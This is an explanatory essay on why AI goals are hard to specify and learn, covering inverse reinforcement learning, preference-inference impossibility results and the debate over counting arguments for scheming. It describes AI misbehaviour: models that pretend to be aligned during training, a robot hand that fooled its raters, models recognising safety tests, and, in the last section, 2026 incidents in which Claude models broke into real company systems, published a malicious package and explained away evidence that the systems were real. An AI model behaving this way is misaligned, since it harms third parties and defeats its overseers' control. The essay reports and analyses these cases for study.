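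Physics gives some reason to doubt that a network trained on everything would arrive at a single complete picture, even if, as a defender of convergence could argue, narrow data produce narrow categories. Physicists describe light as rays when they design spectacles and as waves when they study diffraction, and near the boundary between the two descriptions they need concepts that belong to neither. Even describing a gas by its temperature requires somebody to decide which details to average over. A system with data at every scale might therefore have a patchwork of models instead of one shared set of categories.

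If a machine has human categories, its designers can use them whether it learned them from human data or would have learned them from any data about the world. But the source affects how long designers can rely on the agreement. A superintelligence that ran its own experiments would collect data that no person had selected, at scales that people can't perceive. Its categories should still match ours if they reflect the structure of the world, but they might not if they came from the human training data.

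### Categories that depend on the judge

Yudkowsky uses the example of life support to argue that the boundaries of words like "murder" depend on the values of whoever is judging. If he's right, an AI could predict everything about a patient's heart, lungs and brain without having a variable for whether switching off life support would be murder. Intelligence alone wouldn't lead it to the human boundary, because that boundary isn't a fact about the patient.

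What counts as murder is partly a fact about people, and people are part of the world. A machine would predict court rulings, protests and newspaper columns better if it represented what people believe about murder. Someone's values might even be a rough natural latent, since they affect both how that person votes and what they say to their friends, and both the votes and the conversations give some evidence of those values. So a superintelligence would very likely know a great deal about human values, even if it would never have invented them.

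This reply has limits too. People often say one thing and do another, so you can't recover a single set of values from either their words or their actions. Different people also draw the boundary in different places. And for prediction, the machine needs a model of how people will judge the cases that come up, which is closer to the inspector's opinion than to the steel paperclips. It has less reason to work out what they would conclude about cases nobody will ever put to them.

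These differences suggest a rough order of how likely a superintelligence is to share our categories. Temperature is an excellent candidate, and "tree" and "diamond" are good ones, apart from questions such as which isotopes count. "Happiness" is less certain, because a machine could represent moods very accurately without determining whether a drugged or rewired person counts as happy. Designers most need the categories that are less likely to be shared, such as happiness.

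### Attaching the goal to the category

Even if a superintelligence has a variable that matches human happiness, its goal could still be about something else. For example, an agent rewarded for labels would use the variable only to predict the labels. The theorem about Alice and Bob concerns only their models, so it would hold whatever either of them wanted.

Wentworth treats these as separate problems. His research programme in *The Plan* is to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, and then to "Retarget the Search". Designers would find the part of the system that searches for effective actions and make it search for ways to achieve the chosen concept instead. This assumes that the system has such a part and that designers can redirect it without breaking it.

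The plan avoids having to define happiness, which is an advantage over specifying the goal directly. But the designers would have to choose among variables that nearly always agree, such as a person's mood, the person's own report of it and an observer's opinion of it. They would also have to make sure the goal still referred to the right one as the system learned more.

Even the right variable could fail as a target, just as a smile recogniser could. A powerful search for brain states that maximise a mood variable would go beyond the states people have been in, and the variable might be very high in some that nobody would call happy.

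## Can the goal be learned from human behaviour?

Designers who can't define happiness, or find the right variable for it inside a machine, could let the agent infer what people want from what they do. This approach is called value learning. People reveal their goals all the time, for example by which paperclips they buy and which boxes they send back.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned this idea into a formula. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

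Σ over histories *h* of P(*h* | past, action) × [Σ over candidates *U* of P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)]

A history *h* contains everything the agent does and observes over its lifetime. The first probability is the agent's prediction of what will happen. The second is the probability that a candidate utility function *U* is the right one, given *h*.

Designers still have to supply the candidate goals and their priors. If the intended goal isn't among the candidates, no evidence can raise its probability above zero. Designers could include every computable utility function, but that would also include all the strange ones that resemble "grue".

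They also have to specify P(*U* | *h*), which determines what counts as evidence about the utility function. Dewey's agents can learn any utility function, provided that their designers do this. It is harder than it sounds, because a utility function doesn't predict any observations by itself, whereas a hypothesis about the contents of a box predicts what the agent will draw and so can be tested. If a customer returns a box of plastic clips, this counts against "customers want plastic clips" only if the agent also assumes that customers tend to return things they don't want.

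Averaging over the candidates also requires a common scale. Suppose the agent has enough wire for 100 ordinary paperclips or 10,000 tiny ones. It gives a 95 per cent probability to a candidate that counts only ordinary clips and 5 per cent to one that counts every clip. The ordinary clips score 100 under both candidates. The tiny ones score 0 under the first and 10,000 under the second, for a weighted average of 500, so the agent makes tiny clips. If the designers rescale each candidate so that its best plan scores 1, the ordinary clips average about 0.95 and the tiny ones 0.05, so the agent makes ordinary clips. Rescaling leaves the preferences under each candidate unchanged, so watching people choose between outcomes can't reveal the right scale.

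### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It infers a person's goals from their behaviour by assuming that people act to get what they want. An algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the person's observed actions. This function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the method assumes that the person tries to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

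Real people are inconsistent, so many versions assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(Q(action) ÷ σ)

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose σ is 1 and the algorithm considers two hypotheses about a shopper. Under the first, steel clips are worth one point more to the shopper than plastic ones, and under the second, they are worth one point less. The shopper has a 73 per cent chance of picking steel under the first hypothesis and a 27 per cent chance under the second. Each choice of steel multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, so five such choices multiply them by about 148.

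This can work very well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach, in which researchers at Google learned drivers' preferences from 110 million trips. The learned reward improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists use closely related mathematics to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, so there was little record of behaviour under low ones. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high taxes, then used these preferences to simulate their choices under lower taxes.

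### Rewards that fit equally well

Even if people behave exactly as the algorithm assumes, many reward functions explain the same choices. Rawat and Rust give a formula for generating them. Take any reward *r* and any function *d* that gives a number to each situation. The new reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (average value of *d* in the next situation) − *d*(*s*)

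where β is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later.

We can think of *d* as a deposit. Suppose β is 0.9 and a driver's depot has a deposit of 100. The driver then gains an extra 90 points for taking the road to the depot and loses 100 for leaving it. The loss comes one step after the gain, so it counts as 90 when the driver sets out. The two cancel, so the driver makes the same choices with or without the deposit.

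The deposit matters if the environment changes. Suppose the council reroutes the road so that it leads back to where it began. The learned reward still gives 90 points for taking the road, but the machine never loses points for leaving the depot. A machine that maximises this reward will keep driving round the loop.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour determines a noisily rational agent's reward only up to such deposits, however rich the data. More generally, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies only on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds.

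Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing the same agent in two environments can determine its reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. In the driver's case, we could watch the same person before and after the council changes the roads.

The same ambiguity affects chatbots. Companies often train them with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these choices reveal only differences in reward, and only for the range of answers people compared. The chatbot may still be useful, but its reward model is weak evidence about what people would want in very different situations.

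### A planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that we know how people turn their goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked what happens if we don't know this. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, R), where R is a reward function and *p* is a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with a policy π if *p*(R) = π.

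Suppose a chess player called Tom usually plays well, but in one opening he always takes a pawn with his queen and loses the queen. The table shows five pairs that each predict all his moves.

| Planner | Reward | How a machine would help Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the best move, with a blind spot in this opening | Winning | Warn him about the pawn |
| Always picks the move with the highest reward | 1 for each move Tom makes, 0 for any other | Let him take the pawn |
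| Always picks the move with the lowest reward | −1 for each move Tom makes, 0 for any other | Stop him from making his usual moves |
| Makes Tom's moves whatever the reward is | 0 for every move | Nothing would help or harm him |
| Treats any reward as the first planner would treat its opposite | Losing | Help him lose |

Anyone who knows chess would choose the first pair. In the second, Tom is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he gets. In the third, he is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite goal, and in the fourth he has no goals.

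The planner in the fourth row would also fit any other reward. We could say that Tom wants world peace, or paperclips, and his planner ignores this and makes his usual moves. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Watching Tom play more games won't help, because they already assume that the observer knows his whole policy. The driver's deposits are different, because a second environment could expose them.

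They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do. A policy's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and the reward it earns. For any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible for any policy under any reward function. That worst regret is the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where this gap is biggest. If the machine's policy is in the upper half of that range, it is in the lower half under the function's negative, and Tom's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions.

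### Simplicity and Tom's queen

A Bayesian agent could try to choose between the pairs with a simplicity prior, such as the universal prior. Running any compatible planner on its reward produces Tom's moves, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces those moves. Given that program, we need only a few extra lines to write the second, third and fourth pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length. For example, the second pair's reward is "return 1 if this is the move Tom makes, otherwise 0", and its planner is "pick the move with the highest reward".

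Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to contain details about human error that the policy doesn't determine. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to state how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong present the claim that the reasonable pair is longer as a conjecture, since a proof would require a definition of "reasonable".

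The conjecture is doubtful for Tom. Winning at chess is easy to define, and the shortest program for his moves may well be a chess engine with a blind spot, which is already the first pair. The paper might count a difference of ten bits as "comparable complexity", but if the second, third and fourth pairs each need ten bits more than the first, a Bayesian starts by giving the first pair about 1,000 times the weight of each of the others.

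This advantage doesn't extend to the fifth pair. We can write it just by changing "highest" to "lowest" and "win" to "lose", so it takes about the same number of bits. A simplicity prior therefore barely distinguishes a Tom who is bad at winning in one opening from a Tom who is bad at losing in all the others. The ten bits also depend on the programming language, and nobody knows how to write down human goals as briefly as the rules of chess.

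### Assumptions about mistakes

Noisy rationality excludes the last three pairs, since it assumes people usually pick actions they like. But it infers the wrong goal for Tom. Suppose an algorithm gives him a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake in this position, and he takes the pawn in ten games. The probability of this is 0.05^10 if he wants to win and 0.95^10 if he wants to take the pawn. The odds therefore shift by a factor of 19^10, or about six trillion, towards his wanting to take the pawn. Even if the prior odds were a billion to one that Tom wanted to win, the algorithm would end up about 6,000 to 1 in favour of his wanting to take the pawn. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that repeated mistakes mislead these algorithms, because the model treats mistakes as random and many human mistakes are systematic.

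An algorithm that allows for blind spots can do better. The hypothesis that Tom wants to win but has a blind spot here also gives the ten moves a probability of 0.95^10. The moves therefore don't change the odds between a blind spot and a taste for that pawn, so someone has to decide beforehand how likely each is.

Tom groans whenever he loses his queen, but his groans are evidence of his goal only if designers assume something about what groans mean. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives a similar example. A contestant in a spelling competition says a wrong letter, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. Any human watching would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. But swearing and blushing are behaviour too, and the assumption that he was rationally aiming to swear and blush would explain them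 just as well. To use this evidence, designers have to assume that embarrassment usually means people have failed by their own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It distinguishes between pairs that produce the same behaviour, so behaviour can't support it. Once designers have made such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because supposing that most cases of embarrassment mean similar things is simpler than interpreting each one separately. Designers also need to be careful with the assumption, because an agent that treated avoiding embarrassment as the whole goal might just stop people from feeling any.

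Another option is to assume the goal and learn about the mistakes. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and could then infer what they believed about where to aim. We could do the same for Tom by assuming that he wants to win. But this method assumes the goal that the designers hoped to learn.

In less artificial cases, calling something a mistake is partly a judgement of value. Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette every morning and tells everyone that they want to stop. They may want to be healthy but have a weak will, or they may want to smoke and also to sound sensible. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how economists exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, and how others propose to correct preferences for bias. Deciding what to exclude or correct requires judgements about human flourishing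 that the preferences don't contain.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to an earlier step, arguing that even assuming human values form a utility function is a normative commitment. It adds that a person choosing between options may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, or trying to influence what the machine does later.

Some assumptions about error do not involve values. Researchers could ask Tom to predict his opponent's reply, and if he never mentions the capture of his queen, that is good evidence of a blind spot. It is much harder to find a similar test for whether the smoker's cigarette is a mistake.

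### How people infer each other's goals

People understand each other's goals well enough to cooperate, although they face the same problem. In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart. The adult's hands kept slipping off, so the children never saw it come apart. When given the toy, most of the children pulled it apart. Children who had watched a mechanical device make the same movements pulled it apart much less often.

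The children copied a goal that the adult never achieved. An observer who assumed that people always get what they want would have concluded that the adult wanted to let go of the dumbbell. The comparison with the device suggests that children make a special assumption about people rather than just extrapolating from movements.

Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Their theorem applies to people too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. The cognitive-science reply is therefore compatible with the theorem. It also suggests giving machines the assumptions that people use.

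Owain Evans and colleagues tried something like this with simulated people choosing where to eat. Some could be tempted into a nearby doughnut shop when they had planned to go to a vegetarian café. Others foresaw the temptation, and some didn't know which restaurants were open. The algorithm inferred their preferences fairly well, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it included only six possible planners, none of them anti-rational. The researchers had ruled out most of the strange pairs before they gave the algorithm any behaviour to learn from.

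A machine could instead learn the shared assumptions from people's judgements about one another, but it would then learn what people judge to be mistakes, and those judgements may be wrong. People also agree less than the dumbbell experiment might suggest. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So shared assumptions should work well for dropped toys and lost queens, but they give less guidance on how to treat a person's conflicting wishes.

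### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Any model of human error will be at least a little inaccurate, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy can change the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A model of behaviour is robust to a given inaccuracy if the reward inferred with it is always within some small distance of the true one.

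A longer paper by the same researchers, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proves that the standard models lack this robustness. If an algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5, even if the assumed factor is extremely close to the true one. The same is true if the algorithm is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

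The driver's deposit shows how this can happen. If the deposit is 100,000 and the discount factor is 0.90, the bonus for going to the depot is 90,000 and the later charge also counts as 90,000, so the two cancel. If the factor is 0.91 and the bonus stays at 90,000, the charge counts as 91,000, so going to the depot loses the driver 1,000 points overall. That loss could easily outweigh everything the driver really cares about.

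Such a huge hidden deposit is contrived, and the theorem is about the worst case among all possible reward functions. A prior that gave large deposits very little weight would make this failure less likely. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary applications fail. It is still worrying in the case of a superintelligence, which would use the learned reward in environments very unlike those where people supplied the data.

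Two recent papers study people whose behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average shortfall compared with the best strategy eventually disappears. In general, an observer can then infer the person's favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others, so a machine that couldn't provide the favourite would have no basis for choosing an alternative. If the person is noisily rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation.

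*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people with confirmation bias, who learn more from good results than from bad ones. A biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another with rescaled rewards, so someone who only observes them can't tell them apart. An AI that flatters its users makes this worse by agreeing with their expectations, which prevents the disappointments that might reveal the bias.

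An agent that can influence people can exploit even a small probability that it is wrong about what counts as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that could override someone's will, perhaps with drugs, and give them a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose helping the person normally is worth 5 points. The agent is 99 per cent sure that the drugged person's behaviour is not evidence of what they want, in which case drugging them is worth 0. If it is evidence, drugging them is worth 1,000. Drugging them is therefore worth 10 points on average, so the agent does it. Dewey's formula also allows this, because a history *h* includes whatever the agent does to the people it learns from.

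### Modelling what evaluators believe

One common source of error is that people misjudge what a machine has done. In an experiment at OpenAI in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand sometimes hovered in front of the ball, which looked the same as grasping it on camera, and people rewarded that too.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such ratings by modelling what the evaluator believed. If we know the evaluator thought the hand was grasping the ball, we can attribute the rating to grasping rather than hovering.

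They start from a set of features that the person cares about, such as "the hand grasps the ball". The person's ontology, in their sense, is a function λ that gives the strength of every feature in every possible course of events ξ. Each feature ω also has a reward R(ω), which is positive if the person likes it. The true value of a course of events is

G(ξ) = Σ over features ω of λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

The evaluator can't always see these strengths. A second function, ε, gives the strength that they *believe* each feature has when they see an observation *o*, such as a video. Their rating is

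rating(*o*) = Σ over features ω of ε(*o*, ω) × R(ω)

Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering, and we write their strengths as a pair. The evaluator believes both videos show (1, 0), grasping without hovering, and rates both at 1. We can infer that grasping is worth 1, but hovering could be worth anything, since the evaluator never believed they were seeing it. If a side camera shows the hand hovering, the evaluator believes the video shows (0, 1) and rates it at 0, so we know that hovering is worth 0.

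Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine the true value of every course of events if each list of true strengths is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believed at some point. If designers know nothing about the rewards in advance, this condition is also necessary. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong as long as they are varied enough. The evaluator also doesn't have to see hovering alone. If they believe that another video shows the hand hovering and then grasping, (1, 1), and rate it at 1, subtracting the rating for grasping gives the same value for hovering.

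The theorem assumes that designers know both λ and ε. They could know both for the robot hand, because the simulator records where the hand is. For the diamond in the vault, they would need to know whether the diamond was present when a thief had faked the picture in a way nobody understood, which is the original problem. Lang and Forré concede that designers don't even have an explicit list of the features people use.

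Lang and Forré therefore look for a weaker requirement. A model is enough if it meets the condition on beliefs and covers the person's true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. One way to achieve this coverage is to have a linear translation from the model's features to the person's that is consistent with the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI system, but call this a preliminary proposal.

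### Does learning replace specification?

Lang and Forré also describe a trivial model, with "goodness" as its only feature, that would make the problem look easy. The ontology gives the amount of goodness in every course of events, and the evaluator's beliefs give the amount the evaluator thinks they see. This model fits any values and any ratings. But designers could write it down only if they already knew how good every course of events was, so there would be nothing left to learn.

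Less extreme versions move only part of the specification. In Dewey's proposal, the designers don't have to say which utility function is right, but they have to choose the candidates, the priors and a scale, and decide what people's behaviour reveals. In Bayesian terms, the goal moves from the utility function to the prior and the observation model, which gives the probability of each action or rating for each possible goal.

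Stating assumptions about how people make mistakes can be much less work than listing their goals. The assumption that people groan when they fail covers Tom's blunder with his queen, a misspelt word and a wrong turning, whereas a list of human goals would need a separate entry for each. Designers can also use assumptions people already share about mistakes, and may find it easier to agree that Tom blundered than to agree on a definition of happiness.

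Checking the result is no easier, though. Scientists usually find faults in a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but an agent that thinks Tom wants to lose his queen predicts his moves perfectly. A wrong observation model can also become more dangerous with more data. The error in a hand-written goal stays the same over time, whereas with a wrong observation model, ten games were enough to move the agent from being confident that Tom wanted to win to being confident that he wanted to take the pawn.

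Learning therefore seems easier to get right where people agree on what counts as a mistake and the agent stays in situations like those it learned from, as with driving routes. Designers would have to decide whether the smoker's cigarette was a mistake before the agent could learn anything from it, and recording more mornings wouldn't settle the question.

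## Does it help that AI systems now understand ordinary words?

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text how people use words such as "mistake", "smile" and "harm", so nobody had to define them. A designer can ask for paperclips in plain English, and a current model will assume that they should be big enough to hold paper. Some researchers conclude that specifying goals is now much less of a worry. Others reply that getting a machine to know what people mean was never the hard part.

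### The burning building

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device that resets time until a chosen condition comes true. Your mother is inside a burning building and you want the device to get her out. It doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and ask for the greatest distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You would have to keep adding exceptions to cover burns, terror, the family dog and everything else you care about. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

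A language model changes one part of this story. Your request can be short because the model has already learned most of what you leave out. If you ask it how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire brigade.

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that researchers at MIRI should therefore think alignment easier than they had expected. He thought they had called it hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, but knowledge hidden inside a machine doesn't count as such a function, because the machine might report it falsely or not at all. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered moral questions in sentences that anyone could read, and it usually did what its users meant. Barnett thought designers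 could soon ask its successors to judge any outcome and use the answers as a value function. He agreed that this wouldn't make another AI adopt those answers as its goal.

Barnett supported his account of MIRI's expectations with older sources. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he told the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when Mickey wants it to fill a cauldron, and called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect future models to make that kind of mistake.

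One opponent pointed out that a very short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Another participant answered that the person would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow every decision. That is an advantage for ordinary decisions, but it doesn't help with questions that neither the person nor the model can answer correctly.

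### The attack on counting arguments

A second criticism concerns Yudkowsky's enormous counts of possible categories. About sixteen years after Yudkowsky published *Magical Categories*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, commented that he had implicitly relied on counting arguments in the essay and was too pessimistic about inductive biases. Turner asked a language model about the molecular smiley face case, and it answered correctly. Yudkowsky had also mocked the idea of teaching a machine chess by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Language models trained on records of games can now play chess, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a neural network to evaluate positions.

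Belrose and Pope (2024) develop this criticism in detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticize the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. According to that argument, many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while few would make it honestly helpful.

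They reply with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. After the network has seen 992 correct answers, 19,999^99,999,008 of these assignments still fit those answers. Almost all of them give wrong sums for new pairs, so by the same reasoning the network should almost certainly fail to learn addition. But networks trained like this do add new pairs correctly.

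Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training found a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right, even though many of the bad networks were close by. So training must strongly favour some solutions over others.

This is a good refutation of any argument that relies on numbers alone. One reader of the essay gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible value of the coin's bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that it is close to 0.6. Defenders of counting arguments reply that they meant a weighted count, in which harmful goals have most of the weight even after we allow for what training favours. That would be a valid argument, but nobody has measured the weights. In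 CoinRun, training on a few levels with the coin in a random place made the agent look for the coin far more reliably, which suggests that the stranger alternatives had little weight there.

Wrong goals are still harder to detect than a wrong rule for addition. A network that has learned the wrong rule gives wrong answers, which a test can reveal, but an AI that understood it was in training could give the right answers for the sake of almost any goal. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any of these could lead it to paint the barn.

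Belrose and Pope reject the idea that such an AI must have one true goal behind its behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they think there is no precise fact about which it is "really" after. On their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. They put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

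One of their own examples shows the limits of this view. They describe a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If it searches enough plans, they expect it to choose something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They argue that even a very powerful search wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital. But the patient still doesn't get an operation, because the search has found a plan that scores well on the classifier but isn't what the people who trained it wanted.

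### Knowing and caring

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave the classic reply to the hope that a machine's understanding of what we mean would be enough. If he asked a superintelligence to fulfil his values, he argued, it would understand the request, perhaps better than he did, but it would act on the utility function its programmers had given it. If that function didn't refer to what people meant, knowing what they meant wouldn't change how the machine acted. He added that programmers can't get around this by telling the machine to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. They have to write that instruction into an early version that doesn't yet understand it, and they can't ask the finished superintelligence how.

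Yudkowsky gave Barnett a similar answer. He wrote that getting human values into an AI's predictions is necessary but much easier than getting them into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, explaining that the essay was about how much information a superintelligence's values would have to contain, not about what it would fail to understand.

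Better understanding may also make good and bad goals easier to express by the same amount. Suppose that in a crude model of the world it takes 5,010 bits to pick out "what people want" and 5,000 bits to pick out "what raters approve of". In a much better model, those figures might be 40 and 30. Both goals are then easy to state, but a simplicity prior still gives the second about 1,000 times the weight of the first. These figures are invented, and a better model could narrow the gap or reverse it. The example shows only that a short description of the right goal isn't enough if a wrong goal has a shorter one.

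Language models undermine one part of Bensinger's argument. He expected an AI to be too crude to understand an instruction about human values while programmers could still shape its goals. Today's models understand such instructions quite well, and developers can still retrain them, which is an opportunity the older essays didn't foresee. Yudkowsky admitted to Barnett, "We did not expect GPT-4 to happen." Developers still need a training method that makes a model act on what it understands.

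### Who predicted what

The two sides disagree about what Yudkowsky used to believe, and his writing from 2008 gives some support to each. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data could fully convey the boundary of a category such as "good". This is a claim about what a machine would learn, so Barnett's side can fairly quote it. But in the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that an unfriendly AI would learn what people approve of, because this would help it manipulate them. He thought it would have no reason to work out what they would approve of if they knew all the facts and had time to reflect.

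| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: training data can't fully convey the boundary of "good" | Models judge ordinary cases much as people do, but unfamiliar cases are mostly untested |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: an unfriendly AI would learn what people approve of, but not what they would approve of on reflection | Language models have learned the first, and nobody has an answer key for the second |
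| Bensinger, 2013: a superintelligence could understand a wish and still not act on its intended meaning | Nobody has built a superintelligence, but weaker systems sometimes go against intentions they can recognise |
| Barnett, 2023: models will soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people | Well supported for everyday questions |
| Belrose and Pope, 2024: the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less | A few years of experience can't confirm a probability this low |

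Barnett is right that it has become much easier to specify a goal in plain language. He isn't contradicting Bensinger, since a machine can state the right goal even if another machine, or even the same one, won't pursue it.

### Goals written in prose

Developers now use this ability directly. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both combine firm prohibitions with general principles and explanations, and leave much to the model's judgement, without trying to define "harm" in terms of anything simpler.

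A model doesn't acquire a goal just by reading such a document. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. The model answers a question, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites the answer. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better. The researchers use these judgements to train a reward model, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning.

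The trained model therefore receives the principle as many verdicts about particular answers. As with the warehouse inspector, the model may learn to avoid whatever the judge, here an AI, would call harm. Großmann (2026) makes the related point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a model has to extend a finite set of principles to situations it never met in training.

It is also hard to measure how well models follow their principles. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, so a good score may come partly from recognising the test.

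### The 2026 break-ins

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to Claude mistaking the real systems for part of the exercise.

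In September Anthropic revised this explanation and reported a fourth incident. A search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. The company now blamed biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth.

| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its targets | What made it more likely to stop |
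|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a company's database | They were simulated | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the environment was real |
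| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | The company was real but part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Mythos 5 went furthest. While trying to upload its package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, it at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email account. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed the package before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

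### Did the models misunderstand?

The prompts were misleading because they contained a false statement about the internet and didn't list which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Großmann warns against calling every bad outcome "unintended" after the fact, and says that people should establish the intention independently of the outcome. Here the intention seems clear, because nobody who describes an exercise as a closed simulation wants the model to attack outside companies. For Opus 4.7, though, a misunderstanding explains much of the behavior. The model thought it had permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that it didn't have permission.

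Misunderstanding explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. It attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real. So the model could recognise the evidence as real, but it rarely did so while working on the task.

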